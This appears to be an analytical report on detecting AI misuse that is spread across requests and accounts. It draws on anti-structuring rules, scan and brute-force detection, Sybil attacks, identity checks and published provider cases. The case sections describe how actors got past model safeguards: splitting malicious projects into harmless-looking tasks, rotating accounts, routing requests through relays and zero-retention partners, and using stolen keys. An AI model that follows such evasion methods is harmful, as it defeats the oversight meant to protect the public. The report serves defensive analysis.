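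Since the 1990s, banks have also had to report transactions that look deliberately split, a practice called structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Many law enforcement officials told GAO that the $10,000 rule pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect. This is plausible, because a run of deposits just below a well-known limit looks odd. But it is the officials' impression, and nobody can count the people whose structuring banks missed.

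Most reports on large cash transactions concern lawful business. Banks, casinos and other firms filed about 167 million of these reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, or some 46,000 a day. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through the main government portal. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. During 2023, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports, even with most of those systems included.

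Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, are among the few who track the results of these reports. They started about 35 cases a year from them between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one for every half a million reports filed. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators mostly search them for information on people they already suspect. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to their work, but an estimated 64% could have worked about as efficiently with reports of suspicious activity instead.

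Adding up a person's cash transactions is also expensive for banks. A clerk who takes in $2,000 at noon can't know whether the same person will bring another $9,000 in the afternoon. Some banks therefore record who hands over any amount of cash, and others do so from $500 upwards. Three large banks told GAO that they do it only above $10,000. Combining transactions can also produce reports that are hard to use. One bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and some officials said that large reports can lump together unrelated transactions.

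The government could reduce the burden by raising the threshold. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. But in an earlier study, GAO found that law enforcement agencies worried that even doubling the threshold would cause them to lose intelligence.

In some places, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, has instead lowered the reporting threshold. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Judges have blocked one such order, according to the Identity Project's *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026).

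An AI provider can add up suspicion in much the same way, and account scores already do this. But two mildly suspicious requests may be unrelated, whereas two deposits of $9,000 always total $18,000. The bank also has better evidence of who is making the deposits, while AI providers usually know much less about their users. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners, says a report must give the specific identifying information the bank used, such as a driver's licence number, and not just the words "known customer".

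Providers also keep most evidence for less time. For years FinCEN kept the cash reports available indefinitely, and in 2023 agencies were still opening some that firms had filed in 2014. A provider that deletes unflagged requests after 30 days cannot search older ones.

A provider can forbid splitting in its terms of use, but it can only ban people who do it, and they may return with a new account. Deliberate splitting is also harder for a provider to recognise than for a bank, because the provider's alarm thresholds are mostly secret. If it announced that it would tolerate three suspicious requests a day, someone who sent exactly three every day would stand out. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to avoid, but the provider then can't look for this pattern.

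### Scans that are too slow for a rate limit

Attackers often scan a network before breaking into it, trying many addresses to see which computers respond. Early detectors counted how many addresses an outside computer contacted within a set time. In the early 2000s, for example, the widely used program Snort by default flagged any computer that contacted five addresses within a minute. Such a rule misses slow scans, and it can wrongly flag search engines, which also contact many computers.

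In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues looked at failed connections instead. Someone scanning a network doesn't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the two sites studied, only about 4.4% of addresses had an active computer. Ordinary visitors usually already have the address of a real machine, so they get a response.

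Their detector, threshold random walk, applies Wald's sequential test to these outcomes. Jung and colleagues assumed that an ordinary visitor's first attempt to reach an address succeeds 80% of the time, and a scanner's only 20%. A failure is therefore four times as likely from a scanner as from an ordinary visitor, and the reverse is true of a success. The detector gives each outside computer a score of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each failure and divides it by 4 after each success. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 99, a limit that follows from the error rates they chose. Four failures in a row are enough, since three give 64 and four give 256. As with other sequential tests, waiting longer between attempts doesn't change the score.

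The detector was compared with Snort and with Bro, which both sites were using, on one day of connection records from each site. Bro flagged a computer after it tried to connect to 20 addresses, in most cases counting only failed attempts.

| Site | Detector | Scanners caught | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses contacted before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | Threshold random walk | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
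| Berkeley Lab | Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Berkeley Lab | Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |
| International Computer Science Institute | Threshold random walk | 99.2% | 100% | 4.1 |
| International Computer Science Institute | Bro | 2.9% | 100% | 36.9 |
| International Computer Science Institute | Snort | 2.9% | 100% | 6.0 |

The catch rates are probably too high. Nobody had a complete list of scanners, so Jung and colleagues counted computers with a very high share of failed connections as likely scanners, then tested a detector that looks for failed connections. They admit this is "nearly circular". The gain in speed is more convincing. The new detector caught every scanner that Bro had found in this comparison, and at Berkeley Lab it did so after the scanners had tried about a fifth as many addresses.

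Catching scanners early delayed attackers but did not keep them out for good. Attackers usually broke into a computer within hours when the lab's automatic blocking failed, but needed days or weeks when it worked.

The new method also found more scanners than the lab could block. In one day of the lab's records, it found nearly 14,000, most of them probably worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. Bro had flagged only 122 scanners. The lab's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day, so somebody would have had to decide which scanners to ignore.

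The detector wrongly flagged 33 computers at the lab, and 29 of them were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on traffic from many users. Blocking a proxy cuts off everyone who uses it. An AI provider has the same problem when a firm serves thousands of customers through one account.

In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) judged this kind of detection still effective against evasion. But they pointed out that computers and services now come and go on many networks, which probably makes honest visitors' connection attempts fail more often.

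The amount of scanning is a problem too. Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *immUNITY*, classed 71% of the connections in a 15-minute recording of Japanese internet traffic from 2024 as scans. Inspecting all traffic closely would take too many resources, so their system quickly clears connections that look normal and examines the rest more closely. It identified 99% of the scanning addresses in a separate recording from New York.

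For an AI provider, the nearest thing to a failed connection is a refusal. Scanners fail because they don't know the network, and someone looking for a wording that gets past the model will also fail often. The provider can count those refusals however slowly they come. But a person who breaks a task into innocent questions may never be refused. Counting refusals would not catch Bert, for example, whose plain vocabulary questions all get answers.

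### Password guessing from many addresses

Threshold random walk judges each outside address separately, so it is not designed to catch a scan split among many computers. Password guessers have exploited the same weakness in other detectors. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts from 138 unique addresses in 32 hours, with never more than 20 attempts in an hour. Programs that ban an address after several failures were little help, because few addresses tried more than once or twice.

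In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) detected password guessing spread across many machines by first looking at failed logins across the whole site. At Berkeley Lab, about 7 in every 100 password logins normally failed, mostly because people mistyped or forgot something. Javed and Paxson used Page's cumulative sum to look for a lasting rise of about 10 more failures per 100 logins, and set the alarm limit to give an expected rate of about two false alarms a year.

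An alarm showed that an attack was probably under way, but not who was responsible, so a second program checked everyone who had tried to log in during that period. It excluded people with a history of successful logins and looked for addresses that were probing the lab in similar ways.

Javed and Paxson tested this on eight years of records, after removing the attackers that a simple limit would catch. The site-wide monitor flagged 99 suspected attack periods, 9 of which were false alarms. The system identified 9,306 attacking addresses, two of which had broken in, and wrongly flagged 37 innocent ones. The longest attack lasted about a month and a half. A detector that examined each address separately would have missed all of these attacks.

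When the site-wide total rose, the lab used the similarities to choose which accounts to investigate. This partly solves the problem that a high number of flags across a service doesn't reveal which accounts are abusive. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, suggest also looking for shared software, since attackers who use many computers probably run the same programs on all of them.

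An AI provider would find this method harder to use. The lab had fewer than 5,000 users and about 500 password logins a day, and each login clearly succeeded or failed. The guessers had to make up about a tenth of the logins to raise the failure rate by 10 percentage points. Misuse of a popular AI model is probably a far smaller share of its traffic, and the normal flag rate is less stable. The method would be better suited to monitoring a single business customer with steady traffic.

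The lab could also tolerate more misses than an AI developer can. Its detector would have let through a few dozen password guesses a day, which is a small risk if users choose good passwords, because almost every guess is wrong. But a few dozen useful answers a day from an AI model may be enough for someone to finish what they came to do.

### Attacks that end within minutes

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or server with traffic until real visitors can't get through. The attacker usually sends the traffic from many computers at once. Security companies call an attack "hit-and-run" when it comes in short bursts, often repeated, that stop before the defender can respond.

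Most attacks are now such bursts. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, counted 18.2 million attacks on network connections in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes, up from 90.6% in the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026) and 89% in the third quarter of 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacks are also small by the field's standards. In the latest quarter, 98% stayed below one gigabit per second, though that is still more than enough to overwhelm a server.

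With on-demand protection, a website sends its traffic through a filtering service only after an attack has begun. If an analyst takes five minutes to see the alert and five more to confirm it, and redirecting the traffic takes another five, filtering starts after fifteen minutes, when nearly all of these attacks are over. In terms of the timing condition for raids, the defender takes too long to decide and arrive. The damage may outlast the attack, because even a few seconds of disruption can leave engineers restarting systems and checking data for much longer.

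Cloudflare and similar companies therefore filter traffic all the time and use software to select what to block. Nobody has to redirect traffic, and the software can act within seconds.

Cloudflare sells this kind of protection, so it has an interest in emphasising how short attacks are. Its figures also cover only attacks it blocked, some of which may have been short because the attacker saw they weren't working and gave up. But the reported shares of short attacks are so high that, even if the true figures were somewhat lower, people could hardly respond to most attacks in time.

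Permanent filtering requires a lot of equipment. Cloudflare has 500 terabits per second of capacity, spread over more than 330 cities, and has to run innocent traffic through its filters along with the attacks. The software can mistakenly turn away real visitors before any employee has looked at the case.

Fast blocking doesn't discourage attackers from coming back, since Cloudflare still recorded about 8,200 attacks an hour. Going after the attackers' equipment may have worked better. In early 2026, police forces broke up four large botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. Attacks above one terabit per second then fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. Cloudflare says the police action may be the reason, but new botnets have already appeared. Cloudflare also gives more than 800 other networks a free list of addresses that launch attacks, so they can shut down the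 accounts behind those addresses.

AI providers already have an always-on defence in their live classifiers. But a harmful request can look like any other, whereas a traffic flood has to be big to do harm, which makes it easy to notice. Stopping a flood after ten seconds also restores most of a website's service, but a provider can't take back an answer it has already given. Speed therefore helps an AI provider most when a single request is suspicious enough to block.

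## Can a provider tell that scattered visits come from one actor?

An AI provider may have little more than an email address and a payment card for each account, so it may not know that two accounts have the same owner. Until it links the accounts, it cannot add up their suspicious requests the way a bank adds up cash deposits.

In the earlier example, 200 abusive requests were split across 40 accounts, and five flags triggered an alarm. Linking all the accounts raises the chance of an alarm from almost zero to 97%, and linking only some of them still raises it.

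| Accounts linked | Requests counted together | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 50 | 10% |
| 20 of 40 | 100 | 56% |
| 30 of 40 | 150 | 87% |
| 40 of 40 | 200 | 97% |

Linking the wrong accounts causes false alarms. If the provider mistook 400 students on a university network for one person, and each student had sent five ordinary requests, the group would get about ten flags, enough to trigger the alarm.

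### One person with many names

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have sixteen personalities. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the term in discussing networks where strangers' computers store copies of one another's files. If one computer poses as five in such a network, a file stored with all five is no safer than a single copy.

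In Douceur's model, a computer receives messages from strangers and knows nothing else about them. If no trusted authority vouches for the strangers, the computer can only tell them apart by setting them a task that one party could not do several times over. Suppose a provider makes each new account solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute. Someone with a machine ten times as fast can open ten accounts in that minute. In general, someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate user can pass as ρ users.

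The provider also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, Dev can open any number of accounts with an ordinary laptop by solving the puzzles one after another.

Recommendations from existing users have similar problems. If three users are enough to vouch for a newcomer, anyone who controls three accounts can admit as many more as he likes. Even someone with one weak machine can get around the rule if the honest users check newcomers at different times. He can split 300 honest users into 100 groups of three and introduce himself to each group under a different name.

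Douceur concluded that large networks cannot reliably tell strangers apart without an authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate the problem, but notes that Douceur gives no method for making sure each party gets just one certificate.

Some systems rely on such an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign those addresses, and a change in how they assign them can weaken the network's security. Similarly, an AI provider that asks for a payment card relies on the bank's checks, which are of little use if the card is stolen.

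The result is less discouraging for an AI provider than for a network of strangers, because the provider is a central party that can demand documents and refuse service. It also needs only good reason to suspect that certain accounts share an owner, not proof that every account has a different one.

### Evidence that accounts belong together

Providers describe the evidence they use to link accounts only in general terms, since a detailed list would help people avoid detection. This evidence includes account details, payments, shared network infrastructure and behaviour. Anthropic says it uses metadata (information about accounts and traffic, not the text of requests) to find accounts connected to networks that resell access. It linked one such account to a group it had already banned because both used some of the same infrastructure.

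A single matching feature is usually weak evidence that two accounts have the same owner. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs, and 40 accounts with one owner form only 780. If all 780 pairs match on some feature, and one in every 10,000 unrelated pairs also matches by coincidence, a search for that feature would produce five billion false matches. Requiring a match on two such independent features would leave 500,000 false matches, and requiring three would leave 50.

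The search is much easier if the provider starts from an account it already knows to be abusive, because it then has only about ten million pairs to check, one for each other account. Matching on one feature gives about 1,000 false matches, and matching on two gives an average of 0.1. One flagged account can therefore expose a whole campaign, even if the other 39 accounts have raised no suspicion. The two-feature figure assumes that the features are independent, but real features rarely are. Students at one university, for example, may share a network, a payment arrangement and an assignment.

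In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that it tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts, which pass on other people's requests, to a specific organisation. This lets it act against all the accounts together instead of banning them one at a time. Banning a few can achieve very little, as Anthropic found when one organisation quickly moved its traffic from a banned pool of accounts to another. Anthropic doesn't publish how often such attributions are wrong or how many of an actor's accounts it typically finds.

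### When the evidence misleads

The calculations so far assume that each account has one user. This isn't true of a reseller relay, an intermediary that passes many customers' requests to a provider through its own accounts. Anthropic describes one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account. If Chloe bought access this way, her two clues a day would be mixed in with other customers' requests. The provider would first have to separate her requests from theirs, then link them to any others of hers that the relay had sent through different accounts.

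Relays can also make separate actors look like one. Anthropic found that competing Chinese AI developers had sent requests through some of the same fraudulent accounts. An investigator who relied only on shared infrastructure might have mistaken them for one organisation.

The software for sharing access in this way is easy to find. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services so that other programs can use it. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that the researchers traced, 19.1% could choose or rotate between accounts. Most users of such software probably want to avoid paying rather than to get forbidden answers, and the study did not count users. But the software can hide which user sent a request, whatever the user's purpose. The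 projects appeared even though 58 of the 62 AI services with available terms explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved.

Stolen credentials cause a different problem because they are genuine but identify the victim. A thief who uses a bank's API key looks to the provider like the bank, with its payment record and years of good behaviour.

A provider that linked all of an actor's visits to its own models would still have only part of the evidence if the actor also used other companies' models. Anthropic investigated a network of deceptive dating apps that used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and another model to make pictures. It also found a research platform that sent more permissive models the biology questions Claude would refuse.

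No provider monitors a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that users can also cheaply remove such a model's refusal training. It cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. For tasks that downloadable models already do well, a provider that links all of an actor's accounts may only push the actor off its service.

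### Checking identity documents

Identity checks address Douceur's problem directly by making a government the trusted authority. A laptop can solve a new puzzle for each account, but a passport remains the same document every time it is used. If a provider accepted each document only once, Dev would need ten passports for his ten accounts.

Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail. *Identity verification on Claude* explains that individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also asks some users for government ID and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions.

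An identity check is also milder than a ban, so a provider can justify it on weaker evidence. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example flagged 950 abusive accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. Banning all of them would be unacceptable, but asking them for identification would inconvenience only about one innocent user in a thousand, and most of those users could clear themselves within minutes.

The main objection to identity verification is the risk to privacy. Someone whose face scan leaks can't replace it as they would a password, and someone who wants to ask about an illness or an abusive employer may not ask if their account is tied to a passport. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the GAO has warned about vendors accumulating sensitive identity data, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026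 over the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data.

Anthropic replies that it uses the data only for verification and related legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. Its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. These promises limit what Anthropic does with the data, but Persona could still be breached. If many companies use the same contractor, one breach could expose all of their users, which is the kind of concentration GAO warned about.

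Checking only suspicious accounts puts less data at risk, but users then need to know what counts as suspicious. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* criticised the company's revised privacy policy, which took effect in July 2026, for not explaining when it would require verification. The September report gave resale and unsupported countries as examples. More detail would be fairer to users but would also help people avoid the checks.

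Some innocent people will fail identity checks. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper documents, though people who cannot verify themselves can ask its staff for help. Determined actors can borrow, buy or steal identities. One operator whom Anthropic banned regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. Identity checks probably do most to stop people who need many accounts and can't afford a new identity for each one.

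### Giving known users more access

A provider can also reserve the riskiest help for people it has already checked. Attackers and defenders can send identical requests, so the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) considers who is asking as well as the request itself.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security professionals has had three tiers since October 2026.

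| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming software flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

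These programmes could also make it easier to monitor accounts outside them. Suppose that, once security professionals have moved to verified accounts, the classifier flags 0.1% of the remaining ordinary requests instead of 0.5%, but still flags 5% of abusive ones. In the earlier calculation for a cumulative monitor, each abusive request would then provide about twice as much evidence, and the expected delay before an alarm would fall from 194 requests to about 93. The figures are invented, but any provider whose false alarms come mainly from a recognisable profession should benefit in this way.

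Anthropic considers trusted access essential for advanced biology. In two of its cases, researchers worked on toxins that might lead to painkillers or weapons, and its classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both allow beneficial research of this kind and prevent harm, because the requests may not reveal the researcher's purpose.

Verifying a user's name does not reveal that purpose either. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, at least one of them in what the company called a credible institutional context. A trusted-access programme makes users accountable and helps the provider find all their requests, but someone still has to judge what the work is for.

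The programmes also give AI companies a lot of power over other businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the preview of its Mythos model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

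Anthropic's scheme has since become more open, and people without special access can still use its ordinary models for everyday security work. But new firms are still at a disadvantage. To get Red Team Access without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, a small testing company must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and meet other conditions. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An independent appeal would be a small burden on the companies and would answer part of this objection.

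### Sharing evidence between companies

If an actor splits a task between providers, those providers need to compare evidence to see the whole campaign. A warning from one may also lead another to a known abusive account, which is the easiest starting point for a search.

The largest US developers signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This can include likely attackers and technical signs of an attack. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared information ranging from security vulnerabilities to collections of jailbreaks. Anthropic says it also passes findings directly to other AI companies and to governments, as it did in the dating-app case.

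It is hard to tell how much this helps with linking visits to one actor. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how the agreement works and how firms use it are unclear. A jailbreak report from another company helps a company fix its model but doesn't show that two accounts have the same owner. The Forum has only six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), so the agreement doesn't cover the part of a task that an actor does with a smaller company's model.

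Companies also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In April 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reported that the three companies were sharing information to spot and block distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's answers. But Just Security reports that Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. So the cooperation was probably narrower than the news suggested.

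The restrictions are reasonable because companies that meet to discuss abusive customers could also agree on prices or shut out a customer who competes with them. Lawfare considers legal suspicion of such agreements justified, but argues that uncertainty about the law deters useful work on safety.

In July 2026, two senators introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill to protect companies that share information or assistance in good faith about certain AI risks. A company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that sharing about these risks was its only purpose, and it would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. The protection would not cover boycotts or exchanges of price information, so each company would probably have to decide on its own whether to ban a customer they had discussed.

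The bill covers threats such as weapons development, serious damage to critical infrastructure and theft of AI capabilities by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Ordinary fraud, such as the dating apps, would probably fall outside it. The bill changes only antitrust law, so companies would still have to follow privacy law when sharing customers' details.

Just Security's article, whose writers worked on an earlier version of the proposal, argues that official guidance would not be enough because private parties could still sue. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said that companies could share information about cyberattacks, but doubts persisted until Congress passed a law the following year. That law does not cover the newer AI risks. The wider debate was still open in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked contributors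 whether competitors who agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection.

Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one company wrongly bans a novelist and tells five others, she may lose access to most of the leading models without learning why. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing methods of attack instead of names wherever possible, and by treating another company's warning as a reason to investigate rather than to ban. Both precautions take time, and sharing only methods makes it harder to link accounts.

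Legal duties to report do little to help providers connect scattered visits. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety information from formal reports to government. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU. Neither law requires a provider to tell its competitors about a suspicious account, and a campaign of mild requests might never count as an incident.

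### Keeping records for longer

A provider will find it difficult to link accounts that an actor uses one after another if it deletes the early records before the later accounts appear. If an actor uses 40 accounts in sequence for three days each, the campaign lasts 120 days, but a 30-day log never holds more than about a quarter of it. With the numbers used at the start, an investigator who linked every account in the log on a given day would have about a 10% chance of finding enough flags.

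Anthropic argues that providers need at least some retained data, as well as evidence about accounts and institutions, to offer advanced biology safely. In one of its cases, researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, which hid the content of their requests.

Storing conversations creates a privacy risk because a thief could steal them or a court could demand them, and nearly all of them belong to innocent people. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting the text on schedule and keeping only flags and some account information for longer, since linking accounts relies largely on those records. But the records can also reveal private information. Someone may keep separate accounts for her job and for questions about her health, and a provider that stores enough to link an abuser's accounts can link hers too.

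## What do the published cases show?

AI companies publish reports on some of the misuse they stop. In these reports, splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces sometimes gets it past a model's safeguards, but spreading it over many accounts often fails to hide it. Most of the published campaigns were large or lasted for weeks, so only a few test whether brief, quiet misuse can escape detection.

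The fullest accounts are in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares eleven of them. A dash means that Anthropic did not report that detail.

| Campaign | Duration | Accounts and volume | What exposed it | What the actor obtained | Return after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application through a reseller relay | About an hour | One of more than a dozen customers on one account | – | A complete draft | – |
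| Covert platform for researchers | – | Dozens of researchers | One blocked request | Help with software and editing | Within days |
| Procurement for Russian buyers | – | One account | – | Supplier searches, tender documents, emails | – |
| Surveillance tools aimed at Iranians | – | Free accounts in 16 one-person organisations | – | Malware and phishing pages | – |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | – | Multiple sessions | Internal investigation | Guidance software | – |
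| Fake news in Bangladesh | – | 29 accounts, at least 1,500 headlines | Internal investigation | Headlines and invented stories | Anthropic expects attempts |
| Political tweets in Kenya | Several sessions | One account, batches of 50 tweets | Tip from OpenAI | Tweets that reached no real audience | – |
| Break-ins by a political hacker | A month | Stolen API keys | – | Access to at least 14 targets | – |
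| Fake dating apps | At least two weeks | About 2.36 million messages | – | Chats with at least 25,000 people | – |
| Copying of Claude by Zhipu | At least ten days | 273 accounts, over 3 million exchanges | – | Training data | – |
| Copying of Claude by Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Thousands of accounts, over 151 million exchanges | – | Training data | Quickly, through other accounts |

Anthropic rarely gives both the date an operation began and the date it noticed, so outsiders usually can't work out how long it took to react. They can set a rough upper limit in one case. A group in Russia started building software for a drone swarm in mid-May 2026, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted by the end of August, so the company must have acted within about three and a half months.

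### Short or split-up work that got through

In the shortest case, a customer of a reseller relay had Claude draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers did not block it, and any investigation that took longer than an hour would have come too late to stop the drafting.

The request got through because the application focused on a protective use, which the classifiers allow, although the research could also have served harmful ends. Its brevity wasn't the reason, and the same work spread over a month would probably have passed too. The relay itself was much more conspicuous than this customer, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

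The surveillance-tools case is better evidence that splitting helps. An Iranian actor wanted malware and phishing pages to use against people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks and gave them to Claude in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for those tasks, so it is unclear how much the splitting helped. Splitting also helped in the laboratory against monitors without memory.

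Anthropic eventually linked the actor's 16 one-person organisations and banned the accounts, but by then Claude had helped to build and test the tools. Anthropic saw this engineering work, not live attacks, so the report doesn't show how much harm the tools did.

Anthropic says that the actors in its four cases of weapons development also split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. In the Yemen case, the safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Engineering projects need repeated help like this, and each visit gives the provider another chance to notice. But the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude, so Anthropic could not take them away by banning the accounts.

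A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Like Bert's forty vocabulary questions, these requests all looked innocent. Anthropic describes them as "individually mundane" and says that this makes such work particularly hard to detect. The case supports the idea that a forbidden project can consist largely of ordinary requests. It is weaker evidence about short visits, because the manager used Claude to run much of the bureau's purchasing paperwork.

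The Las Vegas bombing is the only case here that came to light because of violence. On January 1, 2025, a US Army soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel, injuring seven people. The soldier died. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack and had asked about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

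Many of the reported questions could have come from a hobby shooter or someone planning a fireworks display, so a provider that investigated everyone who asked them would investigate many innocent people. The case shows that a person preparing violence can get answers to ordinary-looking questions. There is no public evidence that he spread out his questions to avoid detection, and the answers probably helped him little if he could have found the same facts with a search engine.

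The tweets in Kenya may be the closest example of a small campaign that a provider overlooked. One person used Claude in several sessions to write batches of exactly 50 political tweets that were meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI sent a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. Without the tip, the campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer. It also achieved very little, since Anthropic found that the tweets had not reached real people outside the network that posted them.

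### Spread-out campaigns that companies caught

Anthropic found the covert research platform by investigating one blocked request. In May 2026, its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier had also blocked all the related exchanges, but investigators looked further because the work was worrying and was due to take place at a military research institute. They found that the platform gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

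This counts against the idea that a mild or isolated visit is safe, because a single visit exposed everyone else on the platform. But the discovery was partly luck. The platform would normally have sent such a request through a service with zero data retention, where Anthropic could not have read it afterwards, but this one reached Claude by another route.

The fake-news operation in Bangladesh shows how little activity a campaign may need from each account. One person rotated through 29 accounts, partly to avoid detection, and used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines amounts to about 100 batches, or three or four per account if the person used the accounts evenly.

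Anthropic found the operation anyway. The requests followed a fixed pattern, and the company has since built detection methods based on the operation's behaviour in case the operator returns. The operator was careless in other ways too: the program's file name included the words "fake news", and one internal message contained a boast that nobody knew the news was fake. A campaign with varied requests and a less revealing file name would have been harder to find.

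The largest cases of misuse spread across many accounts are distillation campaigns, which copy a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic attributes several of these campaigns to Chinese AI companies. An exchange is one request and its answer, and the last column shows the average number of exchanges per account, calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Period measured | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
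|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | 282 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Between 5 and 6 |

The Zhipu row covers only the part of Zhipu's traffic used to prepare records of Claude's reasoning for training. Some accounts probably did far more than the average, and proxy accounts may also have carried other customers' traffic.

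An account that sends five or six requests a day would not stand out by volume. Anthropic still caught the Moonshot campaign, which is good evidence that a low request rate per account doesn't guarantee escape from detection. Thousands of accounts leave other signs, such as shared infrastructure. Someone who needed only forty answers could avoid this problem by using a handful of accounts.

These companies had obtained a lot by the time Anthropic acted. Anthropic says Alibaba used the records of Claude's reasoning to help train several versions of its Qwen models. A ban can stop further copying but can't remove what a model has already learned. These campaigns support the claim that detection can come too late, but their size makes them poor evidence about quiet misuse.

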